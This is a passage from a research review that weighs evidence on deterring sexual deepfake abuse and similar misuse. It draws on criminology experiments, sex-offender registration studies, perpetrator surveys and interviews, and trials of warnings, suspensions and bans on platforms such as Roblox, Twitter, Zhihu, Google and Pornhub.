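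Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 participants, who listened to either erotic or neutral stories. The erotic stories again made both men and women say they were more likely to do sexual things that people usually hold back from. The stories did not affect answers about non-sexual behaviour, so random clicking is an unlikely explanation. But the experiments left out the explicit questions about date rape, so they did not retest the finding that matters most for sexual abuse.

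Their results also suggest that arousal weakens sexual restraint but little else, whereas other researchers have found that it affects non-sexual behaviour too. Crosby and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which both men and women took more risks at blackjack when aroused. This is one of the few results based on what people did rather than what they said they would do, but the losses in a card game are immediate and small. It isn't clear whether arousal also affects how people treat a remote risk of prosecution.

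There is less research of this kind on anger. In an experiment published in 2002, the criminologist Lyn Exum varied whether young men had drunk alcohol and whether someone had made them angry before they read about a confrontation in a bar. Exum concluded that the rational-choice account of violence didn't hold up well for men who were both drunk and angry. A man who wants revenge on a former partner may be both on the night she leaves him, but he is less likely to be both throughout a campaign against her that lasts for months.

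Most of these experiments measured intentions, and people may not do what they say they will. Williams and Hawkins mention follow-up studies in which people's predictions of their own offending matched their behaviour over the next year quite closely. But Wright and colleagues suspect that impulsive people boast in response to imaginary scenarios and are more careful in real life, which would make them look harder to deter than they are. Scenarios also direct people's attention to consequences they might otherwise ignore, which would make them look easier to deter. Nobody knows which error is larger for sexual offences.

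### Arresting violent partners

Police experiments on domestic violence measured actual behaviour in an offence that often involves anger and a wish to dominate. In the early 1980s, Lawrence Sherman and Richard Berk persuaded Minneapolis police to choose at random how to treat suspects in less serious domestic assaults. Officers arrested some suspects, gave others advice and ordered the rest to leave home for eight hours. In 314 cases, police records over the next six months showed roughly half as much repeat violence by the arrested suspects as by those sent away. Most of the arrested men were free within a week, so time in custody can't explain much of the difference.

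By itself, this would be a serious problem for Chambliss's theory, which implies that legal threats should do little about such offences. But researchers who repeated the experiment in five other places got mixed results. In Milwaukee, Sherman and Douglas Smith found that arrest reduced repeat violence among men with jobs and increased it among unemployed men. They argued that an arrest frightens people who have something to lose but may only anger people who don't.

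The police assigned arrests at random but could not assign jobs, so employed and unemployed men may have differed in other ways that mattered, such as drinking or past violence. Christopher Maxwell, Joel Garner and Jeffrey Fagan later combined more than 4,000 cases from the five replications. They found that arrest modestly reduced repeat aggression on average and had no general tendency to make matters worse. The harm to unemployed men's partners is therefore much less certain than the average benefit, though a company or police force would be unwise to ignore it.

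These experiments are still the best evidence that a sanction can restrain people whose motives are largely expressive. They also support the idea that a teacher who makes a sexual image of a colleague is easier to deter than a man with no job or reputation to protect, provided the sanction threatens what the teacher values.

### Registering offenders and exposing them

An identity check reveals who a user is only to the company. The closest parallel outside the internet is probably the registration of sex offenders in the United States, where states introduced two kinds of law, often at different times. Registration laws require convicted sex offenders to give the police their address and other details, which the police keep confidential. Notification laws make those details public, for example on a website or in a local newspaper.

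Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, studied reported sex offences in 15 states as these laws came into force. The data didn't show whether a registered person had committed a particular offence, so they used the size of the register to separate the laws' effect on registered people from their effect on everyone else. An empty register can affect only people who aren't on it, such as potential first offenders who fear being added. If a law's effect changes as the register fills, the change probably comes from the people on it.

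The table gives their estimates, in offences a year per 10,000 residents. The average was 9.17.

| Law | Effect with an empty register | Further effect of each registered offender per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with the police | 0.36 more, not statistically distinguishable from zero | 0.098 fewer |
| Public notification | 1.17 fewer | 0.082 more |

Private registration seems to have reduced offending by people on the register without deterring others. Offences fell mainly against friends, acquaintances and neighbours rather than family, and these were the cases in which local police could most easily connect a victim with a name on the register. Offences by strangers did not detectably rise, so registered offenders don't appear to have switched to victims they didn't know.

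Public notification had the opposite pattern. It apparently deterred potential first offenders, reducing offences by almost 13 per cent, but the benefit shrank as the number of exposed offenders grew. If R is the number of registered offenders per 10,000 residents, then notification changes the number of offences by

−1.17 + 0.082 × R.

The two terms cancel when R is about 14. With 4.7 registered offenders, notification prevents about 0.78 offences, but at the average of 16 it has no clear effect. Prescott and Rockoff suggest this is because people whose crimes are already public have less to lose from another conviction. Harassment, loneliness and unemployment may also make a law-abiding life less attractive to them.

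These estimates rest on offences reported to the police and on approximate register sizes. Earlier studies had mostly found little effect from either kind of law, and the review chapter *Sex Offender Registration and Notification* says that considerable research casts doubt on whether the laws make the public safer. The contrast between the two laws is suggestive, but the exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on.

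An identity check also differs from a sex-offender register because it can cover people who haven't done anything wrong. A registration law doesn't help the police catch a man who isn't registered, which may be why it doesn't deter him. An identity check makes a user easier to trace from his first request, so it could deter people who have no record. The parallel with registration is closer for people a company has already banned. Registration probably worked because the police watched the people on their lists and thought of them when someone reported a crime. A company would have to do something similar, such as comparing each new customer with the people it has banned, because a passport scan that nobody looks at again would deter much less.

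Publishing the names of banned users might frighten more first offenders than a private check does. But it would also give people already named one less major reason to stop, and it would seriously harm anyone the company had accused by mistake.

### From arrest to a closed account

The employed men in Milwaukee had reason to fear that an arrest would cost them their jobs, whereas an employer won't normally hear about a closed chatbot account. The finding that people with more to lose are easier to deter should therefore apply much more to police referrals than to bans. One exception would be a man who uses the same account for work and has to explain to his manager why he lost it.

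AI companies can screen every request that passes through their servers, so in principle they could make detection far more certain than the police can for burglary or assault. But users can't see a classifier the way drivers can see a patrol car, so they will judge the risk partly by what has happened to them so far. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, describe research on serious young offenders who raised their estimate of the risk by about 5 per cent on average after each arrest and lowered it when they got away with a crime. A man who makes several sexual deepfakes without hearing from the company will probably conclude that nobody is watching, even if a reviewer is about to check his account. A mild response to a first attempt may therefore be more useful than a severe response to a tenth.

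Bans could also prevent more expressive misuse than instrumental misuse, even if they deter less of it. Tyler explains that imprisoning offenders reduces crime less than one might expect because someone else often takes over the opportunity, as when a new drug dealer replaces an imprisoned one. If a company bans a man who sells sexual deepfakes, his customers can buy from another seller, but nobody is likely to take the place of a man banned for using AI to get revenge on his former partner.

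## Surveys and interviews: why people misuse AI and how they see the risk

Few people who admit to making sexual deepfakes say they did it for money. Most mention curiosity, showing off, joking or revenge, so their misuse was largely expressive. Researchers know much less about how these people saw the risk of punishment, because the large surveys asked mainly what people did and why, and the interviews with offenders included only people who had not been deterred.

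### Reasons people give in surveys

*AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 3.2 per cent admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent, according to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026). People who created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. People who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Among creators, 22 per cent wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12 per cent wanted money, compared with 26 and 20 per cent of sharers.

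Hedrih doesn't say whether respondents could give more than one reason. If they could, some of the 12 per cent who mentioned money may also have wanted revenge, so the share who acted for money alone may be smaller. Either way, about 88 per cent of creators did not mention money.

The rates were 6.1 per cent in the UK, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the US. Each country had about 2,400 respondents, so a simple average would be 4.1 per cent, not 3.2. The researchers probably weighted each country by its population, as Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) did in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, an earlier survey of ten countries. This would lower the total to about 3.2 per cent, because far more people live in the US than in the other two countries combined. The country rates imply that only about 300 respondents admitted to any of the three acts, so the 12 per cent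 of creators who wanted money are at most about 35 people, too few for a precise estimate.

Some respondents may also have said they were trying out new software because that is easier to tell a survey company than that they wanted to see a colleague naked. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners, which is hard to reconcile with most creators only testing a tool, since they could have tested it on a picture of themselves. But if even half of those who mentioned experimenting were telling the truth, many offenders are more like the curious man in the earlier example, whom a modest obstacle might stop, than the man who torments his former partner for months.

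### What offenders say in interviews

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from June 2024 with ten Australians who had made sexual deepfakes and fifteen who had been victims. A recruitment company found all the participants in its database. Eight of the ten perpetrators were men, and their average age was 37.

Those who wanted revenge were angry with former partners. A man the researchers call Eugene, whose boyfriend had cheated on him and left, set up profiles in the boyfriend's name on three dating apps and filled them with altered photographs. Jesse sent sexual images of a former lover to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he had felt "out of control", though he knew how much harm he might do.

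Others said they were curious about what the tools could do, particularly those over 35, who had grown up without anything similar. But curiosity was rarely their only motive, and all ten had both made and shared images. Several wanted their friends' approval. Luca made pictures of male friends in sexual scenes with other men for stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Louis's friends admired his technical skill, and he recalled that nobody had told him not to send the images.

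The interviewers asked the perpetrators whether they had known that the police could charge them, but Flynn and colleagues don't report the answers. None of the ten had faced a legal sanction. One man's former partner threatened to go to the police but didn't. Three victims tried to report what had happened, but the police took no action, telling one to change her phone number and another to delete the photograph. None of the perpetrators quoted in the article mentions a warning or a ban from the AI tool. Most of them would have learned from their own experience that the risk was low.

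Eugene's case is the most informative about detection. He was furious, but he avoided choosing photographs "that could be traced to me". The thought of being identified affected how he took revenge but did not stop him. This supports the earlier doubts about treating revenge as a loss of control, but also suggests that some vengeful people will respond to better detection by covering their tracks.

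All ten had shared the images they made, so they can't represent people who keep theirs private. Some of those people may still write about their images anonymously. In *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, Le and Döring (2026) collected 134 Reddit posts about particular cases of sexual deepfakes. They sorted the perpetrators' posts into two groups, one about regret and guilt and the other about excitement and addiction. A small push may be enough to stop someone who already feels guilty, but someone who feels addicted may carry on even while wanting to stop. People who post confessions probably feel more guilt than most, so the posts can't show how common either feeling is.

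### How much misuse is for money

Other researchers give money a larger role. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that financial gain appears to be "one of the primary motivators", citing work by Silverman and Mantzarlis. It also lists curiosity, power, revenge and the wish to demean or silence victims. This can be compatible with the survey, because the importance of money depends on whether one counts people or images.

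Suppose that 12 of every 100 creators sell their images and make 200 each, while the other 88 make three each. The sellers would then make 2,400 of the 2,664 images, or 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but output does vary enormously from person to person. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, mentions one person who made 600 sexual deepfakes of K-pop singers. A survey would count him as one respondent, the same as a man who made a single picture of his former wife.

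Surveys and interviews also reach different parts of the trade. Professional sellers have good reasons not to tell a market-research company about their business. In Flynn and colleagues' Australian interviews, only victims mentioned money. Four described sextortion, in which someone they had met online threatened to send sexual deepfakes to their friends unless they paid. The people behind such schemes may live abroad and are unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

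A marketplace has the opposite bias, because everyone who fills an order there gets a reward. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, nearly half of all bounties on Civitai were for adult content, and the share was rising. But a single bounty can involve both instrumental and expressive misuse, because the person making the image may want the payment, while the person paying for it wants the image.

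The choice of sample also changes who the victims appear to be. About nine in ten deepfake targets on Civitai were female, yet people in the survey more often reported sharing images of men (56 per cent) than of women (41 per cent). Pranks like Luca's may explain part of the difference, since friends share such pictures in private chats and don't need to post a bounty. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 56 per cent of the people shown in sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan were not celebrities. It argues that earlier research missed this partly because images of ordinary people don't spread as far. Studies that look only at widely shared images will therefore underestimate the proportion of victims who are ordinary people, such as former partners.

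Whether someone makes money is also an imperfect test of motive. In some South Korean chat rooms, members could supply abusive images of women, or proof that they had harassed someone, instead of paying an entry fee. A man who makes a deepfake to get into such a room has an instrumental motive, even though he earns no money and gets more sexual material in return. He would probably fear expulsion from the room more than losing an AI account.

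The survey is the better guide for a company deciding how to treat accounts, because a ban applies to a person and most people who admit to this behaviour aren't running a business. Sellers deserve more attention if the aim is to reduce the total number of images.

### Do laws fail because people still break them?

Umbach and colleagues made a stronger claim about deterrence than the data from their ten-country survey can support. In mid-2023, they asked 16,693 adults about deepfake pornography, and 1.8 per cent admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share it. Because some of these people lived in countries with laws against it, they suggested that such laws are not enough to deter people. The table gives their figures and their description of the law at the time.

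| Country | Law covering sexual deepfakes | Adults who admitted to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Criminal law in four states | 2.6% |
| Australia | Criminal law in some states and territories, national civil scheme | 2.4% |
| South Korea | National criminal law | 1.2% |
| Mexico | None | 1.2% |
| France | None | 1.1% |
| Spain | None | 0.8% |
| Denmark | None | 0.7% |
| Poland | None | 0.5% |
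| Netherlands | None | 0.4% |
| Belgium | None | 0.3% |

A law may deter some people even if others still break it. Burglary, for example, happens in every country that forbids it. To judge how well a law deters people, one needs to know how many would have offended without it, but the people it deterred look exactly like people who were never tempted.

We can't tell from the table whether the laws reduce misuse. The average rate is higher in the three countries with some legislation (2.1 per cent) than in the other seven (0.7 per cent), but countries may pass laws because they already have a serious problem. If a law cut one country's rate from 4 per cent to 2, that country would still look worse than a neighbour with no law and a rate of 1 per cent. Respondents also reported everything they had done since turning 18, which could include acts from before a law existed. Most Americans lived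 outside the four states with criminal laws, so the American figure is weak evidence about those laws. The samples are also small, and the true South Korean rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, a range that includes the estimates for Mexico, France, Spain and Denmark.

A fair test would compare the change in the rate after a new law with the change over the same period in similar places that kept their laws the same. The two surveys can't be used this way. The Australian rate was 2.4 per cent in the first and 3.5 per cent in the second, but the first counted only deepfake videos, while the second also counted photographs. The summary of the ten-country survey on Google Research's *Rebecca Umbach* page makes the more modest claim that legislation alone isn't enough, which is easier to defend.

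Umbach and colleagues also give a better reason to doubt that these laws deter people. A law deters people only if they know about it and expect the authorities to enforce it. Very few people had been prosecuted, and many victims never find out about the images. Only 28 per cent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and many of those who added comments didn't know whether their country punished it. The laws of 2023 may well have deterred few people, probably because offenders had little reason to expect punishment. That would have weakened the laws' effect on sellers and vengeful partners alike, so it isn't evidence that people with expressive motives can't be deterred.

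### Creators with a name to lose

People who make political propaganda have given more detail about the risks they see. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The interviewees who make content, such as influencers, political consultants and founders of AI companies, were all in India.

Several had held back because they feared the law. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, which is specific deterrence. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, founder of a synthetic media company, stopped work for a time after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal and the prime minister called for a ban. This is closer to general deterrence, since he was reacting to somebody else's case. He later put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who ran a marketing firm and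 a successful Instagram page, feared his colleagues more than the police. When he was younger, he had considered making quick money dishonestly, but the industry was small and he expected that nobody would hire him afterwards.

Troll groups and content farms, which build audiences to sell, have less to fear. They can rename an account, delete its old posts and start again. Daepp and colleagues apparently didn't interview the people who run these accounts, so this claim rests on what others said about them and on how easily accounts can change identity.

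Vishwakarma and the owner of a content farm both want to earn a living, so motive doesn't explain the contrast. Vishwakarma held back because people could link a deception to him, and he had a career to lose. A teacher who makes a sexual image of a colleague has as much to lose as Vishwakarma, but he may feel as safe as the content farm's owner if he uses an app that doesn't record his name.

The Indian creators often changed what they made instead of giving up. They used cartoonish pictures or labels to make it obvious that an image came from AI, which lowered their legal risk and still got the political message across. Making this obvious removes much of the harm from a fake speech, but it would do much less for a woman in a sexual deepfake, who can suffer even when every viewer knows the picture is fake.

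Indian fact-checkers also told Daepp and colleagues that people used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, less often to make fakes after it began charging $1 a month. The researchers attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to an identified account, rather than to the fee. They may be right, but the effort of entering a card number could have had the same effect, and some users may have moved to a free tool.

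Daepp and colleagues suggest that sexual deepfakes spread more widely than political ones partly because their makers don't need a lasting reputation and the law is unclear or unenforced. They also cite studies in which members of sexual-deepfake communities worried about legal consequences. People may worry about a law and still offend while they see nobody arrested under it.

### When the offender thinks it is a joke

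Someone who regards a deepfake as a joke may not see that a sanction could apply to him. Idris, another of the Australians Flynn and colleagues interviewed, thought images were harmful if people made them maliciously and passed them off as real, but not if they were clearly jokes. In the 1950s the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called this kind of reasoning a technique of neutralisation. A person accepts a rule but finds a reason to exempt his own act, for example that nobody was hurt or that the victim brought it on herself. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people altered pictures of a woman, which they had taken from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site. A few members raised concerns, but the group decided the pictures were fair game because she had put them online.

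People who keep their images to themselves may find it even easier to make an exception. The 7,231 respondents in the three-country survey strongly condemned sexual deepfakes in invented cases, but judged those made only for personal use less harshly than those made to be shared, according to Google Research.

A man who thinks like Idris might agree that companies should ban abusers and never suspect that he is one. In the simple model, his estimate of p is close to zero, even if he assumes that the company reads everything, because he sees nothing to punish in what he does. Better classifiers won't worry him until the company contacts him. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* warns that such denials weaken any deterrent effect.

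Yet he may be among the easiest people to deter once someone tells him that the rule covers jokes. He gains little from a laugh at a stag party and can get one in other ways, and he probably has friends and a job he would rather keep. A single message on his screen could make him take seriously a risk he had thought was almost zero, whereas an experienced seller would learn nothing new from it.

Many young people may never have received such a message. Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people, including teachers, police officers and platform staff, and found that schools generally don't talk to students about the risks of apps that undress people in photographs, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Umbach and colleagues proposed that image tools block attempts to make sexual deepfakes, or at least warn users about the harm. They also suggested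 that users acknowledge the possible consequences when they sign up. They didn't test either idea.

Some people who say they were joking know that they are hurting someone. Idris chose his target because friends were already teasing the man for seeming gay, so the humiliation was part of the fun. Warning such a person that his picture will cause distress may not deter him, but warning him that he could lose his account or face the police still might. Earlier surveys of students found that people offend less when they expect those close to them to disapprove, but Louis's friends applauded. A company's warning probably has its best chance of working while the offender is alone with the tool, before friends have encouraged him.

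## Experiments on online platforms: warnings, suspensions and bans

Games, social networks and search engines have tested warnings and suspensions on real users. Most of the misconduct in these studies was insults, hate speech or attempts to find illegal sexual images, which rarely earn anyone money. The studies therefore come closer than research on arrest and prison to showing how account sanctions affect expressive misuse, although none took place on an AI service.

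### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Roblox is an online platform where people play games that other users built. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments that Roblox ran for 26 days in July and August 2024. When moderators upheld a complaint against someone aged 13 or over, Roblox chose the length of the suspension at random. For a first violation within a month, 511,304 users were suspended for either an hour or a day. For a second violation within a month, another 262,745 users were suspended for either a day or three days.

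Every case began with complaints from other users, and the company left out the most serious violations. Its example of a suspension notice concerns bullying or harassment. Much of the misconduct was probably expressive, but Gleason and colleagues don't report motives or how many users were running scams, for example.

A user counted as reoffending if Roblox caught them breaking any rule after the suspension began, including on other accounts that its systems had linked to them. Suspending people for a day instead of an hour reduced the proportion who reoffended from 27.0 to 25.2 per cent, a relative fall of 6.7 per cent. Suspending people for three days instead of one reduced it from 47.2 to 43.4 per cent, a relative fall of 8.1 per cent. These reductions are small for suspensions that were 24 times and three times as long, much as the research on prison sentences would suggest. Everyone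 in the experiments was suspended, so the results can't show how much better a suspension works than doing nothing.

Many users seem to have evaded the longer suspensions. Once the one-hour suspensions had ended, but while the one-day suspensions were still in force, reoffending was only 33 per cent lower in the one-day group than in the one-hour group. It would have been 100 per cent lower if nobody had evaded the suspension. The equivalent figure for three-day suspensions was 26 per cent. Gleason and colleagues conclude that people probably switched to other accounts.

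They also report that the benefit faded quickly after the longer suspension ended but was still measurable three weeks after the suspension began. However, their totals include everyone who had reoffended since the start, so a difference from the first few days stays in the later figures. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, avoids this by including only people who did not reoffend in the first week.

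| Suspension | Reoffended within 7 days | Reoffended within 21 days | Of those who hadn't by day 7, reoffended by day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, first violation in a month | 20.5% | 38.6% | 22.8% |
| One day, first violation in a month | 18.6% | 37.4% | 23.1% |
| One day, second violation in a month | 38.2% | 63.0% | 40.1% |
| Three days, second violation in a month | 33.5% | 60.1% | 40.0% |

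After the first week, the length of the suspension made almost no difference. This calculation is rough because Roblox had observed fewer people for three weeks than for one. The longer suspensions may also have left more habitual offenders among those who hadn't yet reoffended, which could hide a small deterrent effect. But most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping people out, or making them careful, for a few days, which looks more like brief incapacitation than lasting fear.

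People with no earlier violations responded more strongly to longer suspensions than habitual offenders did, as the revised theory of commitment would predict. Among users with a clean record, lengthening the suspension from an hour to a day reduced reoffending from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, a relative fall of almost 13 per cent. Among those with five or more earlier violations, it reduced reoffending from 41.5 to 39.7 per cent, a relative fall of about 4 per cent. Some of the users with a clean record may have offended less only because they played less, since their total time on Roblox fell by 5 per cent.

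The difference between novices and frequent violators almost disappears when measured in people instead of percentages. Suspending users for a day instead of an hour led to about 16 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 novices and 18 fewer per 1,000 frequent violators. Frequent violators are harder to influence, but so many of them reoffend that a smaller percentage reduction stops about as many people. A company would therefore gain nothing by reserving longer suspensions for novices.

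### Threats and reminders on Twitter

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the threat of suspension could reduce hateful language on Twitter. They registered their hypotheses before they began. In the summer of 2020, they identified accounts that had posted hateful terms and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users, choosing only followers who had used a hateful term in at least 3 per cent of their recent tweets.

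The researchers randomly assigned followers to receive either no message or a single public tweet from an account the researchers had created. The tweet named the suspended user, gave hateful language as the suspected reason and warned that the follower could lose their account too. Its six versions varied in how bad they made a suspension sound, how credible the threat was and how legitimate the sender seemed. In the version designed to seem least legitimate, the sender admitted not knowing much about Twitter.

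A warning reduced the share of hateful tweets over the next week by 10 per cent, or 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7 per cent. The researchers found no effect over a month. No version of the warning made people more hateful, but the warnings came from a stranger, and the researchers caution that people might react differently to an official warning from Twitter.

The tweet that sounded most legitimate did best, with a fall of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, and the two about the consequences of a suspension did worst. This fits Sherman's defiance theory, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them. A prompt that made no threat seemed to work in Twitter's own test. The company asked people to reconsider a possibly offensive reply before posting it, and 34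 per cent either reviewed the reply or didn't send it.

Yildirim and colleagues expected warnings to work better on people with many followers and on people who used their own names and photographs, but found no evidence of either. The result for real names isn't very surprising, because the platform doesn't tell a suspended user's employer or family what he posted. The result for followers is harder to explain, since a suspended user loses his audience. This second result counts somewhat against the prediction that people who offend for status are easier to deter, although the experiment may have been too small to detect such differences.

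Deleting a post may do less to change its author's behaviour than warning him. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) reproduces an abstract describing two field experiments in which a researcher reported randomly chosen hateful posts. The reports made Twitter more likely to remove the posts, but didn't make the people who wrote them less likely to post hate again. The people attacked in the posts became more active, so removal can help victims even when it doesn't deter offenders. Similarly, an AI service that refuses a request without mentioning the user's account may do little to change what he tries next.

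### When people push back

Psychologists call the urge to resist a restriction reactance. People who feel that someone has taken away a freedom want it back, and may respond by doing the restricted thing more than before. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters to them and weaker when resisting would have serious consequences for them. Unlike the defiance in Sherman's theory, reactance doesn't require a person to think the sanction unfair or to feel shamed by it.

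In *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues looked for reactance on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Zhihu bans people for spam, abuse and other violations, usually for one day to two weeks. The researchers followed 34,258 active users for four months from September 2020 and compared how much people's posting changed after their first ban with how much it changed among people who weren't banned.

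Users posted about 13 per cent more answers after the ban ended, and the increase lasted around six weeks. Their answers were also worse. They were 26 words shorter on average, and contained more opinion, more negative language and fewer words that express reasoning, such as "because".

Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a summary of the final version of the study, gives the increase as 12.7 more answers in six weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier version, where the average active user posted only about four answers in that time. The figure could be a mistake for 12.7 per cent, which is almost exactly what one of the earlier models implies. If banned users did post 12.7 more answers each, the backlash was several times larger than the earlier version suggested.

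Users whom Zhihu had recognised, by giving them a badge or highlighting their answers, reacted differently. In the early version, their posting rose less after a ban or not at all. According to the summary of the final version, they posted less after a ban, and their posts were better and more appropriate. The researchers think that recognition made these users feel they belonged, so they took the ban as criticism from their own group. Recognised users also had more to lose from another ban, which would explain the result equally well. Zhihu doesn't give out badges at random, so the people who earn them may also be more conscientious to begin with.

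The bans also weren't random, so someone banned during an unusually talkative month might have kept posting a lot without the ban. More importantly, the study mainly measured the quantity and quality of people's posts, not how often they broke the rules again. A user who comes back irritable and posts more may still avoid whatever got him banned. These results show that a temporary ban can leave people angrier and more active, but they are weak evidence that it increases misuse.

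The evidence from Wikipedia is cruder. Zhang and colleagues cite a descriptive study in which 18 per cent of blocked users broke the rules again and 30 per cent left altogether. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have stopped or left without a block.

### Warnings to people seeking illegal sexual images

Researchers in Australia tested warnings on people who were about to do something sexual, and possibly illegal, in private. They built a working fitness website for young men and placed fake pornography advertisements on it. Visitors who clicked on one didn't know they were in an experiment.

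In the first trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised "barely legal" pornography as a lawful substitute for images of child abuse. They randomly assigned 419 people to five groups. One group went straight to the site's entrance page, where they could click to enter or leave. The others first saw one of four warnings. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime-prevention research, two of these concerned harm. One warned that the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children, and the other that the women shown might suffer lasting distress. The remaining two concerned the law. One warned that the police might use internet addresses to trace users, and the other that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

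Of those who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter, compared with about half of those warned about tracing or the law. The warnings about harm had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. This is useful to AI companies because it suggests that men seeking private sexual gratification will respond to the risk of being identified even when the thought of hurting someone doesn't affect them. But the two harm groups had only about 70 people each, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

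A second trial comes closer to sexual deepfakes. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 60 per cent tried to enter the site, compared with 43 per cent of those who first read that it was a crime to share sexual images of people who looked under 18, and 38 per cent of those who also saw a cartoon of a man being arrested for it. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

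The warning worked even though a man with a picture of an adult could have decided that it didn't apply to him. The trial doesn't show how many visitors would have uploaded anything, because the site falsely appeared to be under maintenance as soon as they clicked. Some may only have been curious.

In both trials, people who saw a warning also had to get past an extra page. This could account for part of the effect, because some visitors leave at every step. If each page had put off the same proportion of the visitors who reached it, a blank extra page would have cut entry from 73 to 53 per cent in the first trial and from 60 to 36 per cent in the second. This calculation almost certainly overstates the effect of an extra page, since people who click through one page are more determined than average. In the first trial, the harm warnings added the same extra page but had less effect than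 the legal warnings, so the legal threat probably mattered. The second trial had no such comparison, and neither trial included a page with a neutral message.

### Warnings on search engines and Pornhub

Large companies now show similar warnings to people whose searches suggest that they want sexual images of children. From March 2022 to August 2023, Pornhub users in the UK who made such a search saw a warning that the material was illegal and a chatbot that offered help. The chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and such searches fell, according to the *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, published by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that helped develop it. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances.

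About 82 per cent of the people who saw the warning didn't make another such search in the same session. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar people who saw no warning, so nobody knows how many would have stopped after one attempt anyway. Pornhub also showed the warning page instead of search results, so some users may have given up because the search didn't work, not because the warning frightened them. The number of people involved is also uncertain, since Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues report in *reThink Chatbot* 2.77 million sessions from the charity's data and 2.2 million from Pornhub's owner.

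In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), Umbach, Hunt and colleagues studied a change Google made to its warning in February 2025. The old warning mainly told people how to report abusive images. The new one focused on the consequences for the person searching and on where to get confidential help. The researchers compared almost 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new warning with about 370,000 in five countries that had no warning before or after the change.

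The new warning reduced the proportion of people who searched again in the same session by 3.8 percentage points, beyond any change in the comparison countries. The nine countries already had a warning, so this figure measures the gain from better wording and design, and the total effect of warning people could be larger. The countries weren't chosen at random, and news of arrests distorted the figures for two weeks. Google added the threat and the offer of help at the same time, so the study doesn't show which of them worked. People clicked on a link to help in only 0.73 per cent of sessions.

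Threats of tracing should work less well where people believe that nobody can trace them. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested messages in this kind of setting on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Ahmia blocks searches for child abuse images and offers a link to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven days in autumn 2025, it showed a randomly chosen message, either a neutral one or one of eight about harm, the law, self-control or distress.

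About 12 per cent of the neutral messages led to a click for help. All eight alternatives did better, and a message that searching adds to the harm children suffer did best, at roughly 20 per cent. Messages about arrest and losing one's job came in between. These results are compatible with the Australian trial, in which harm messages did poorly, because a man may click for help after reading about the harm he causes and still carry on searching.

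The researchers found no sign that the new messages reduced prohibited searches on Ahmia. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Ahmia also couldn't follow individual users, and it had shown a warning before the experiment, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without one. In Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three in four people who recalled seeing a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. That figure includes both people who stopped and people who only reflected on their behaviour.

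An AI service with accounts is more like Google or Pornhub than Tor. It usually has a user's email address and perhaps his payment card details, so a warning that it could identify him is believable.

Women may also respond differently from men. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial in an online game, in which high-risk players received messages meant to prevent them from committing or suffering sexual grooming. The study reports lower risks only for female players, so it is little help in judging how to deter the men who commit most offences of this kind.

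### Whether warnings beat punishment, and for how long

The Australian warnings reduced attempts by 17 to 25 percentage points, whereas longer suspensions on Roblox reduced reoffending by two to four percentage points. The studies differ too much to show that warnings work better than punishment. The Australian experiments tested a warning against no warning on people who had just met a temptation, and measured whether they clicked seconds later. Roblox compared longer suspensions with shorter ones among users it had already caught, and tracked them for weeks. A direct test would require a platform to assign warnings and suspensions at random for the same offence, which none of these studies did.

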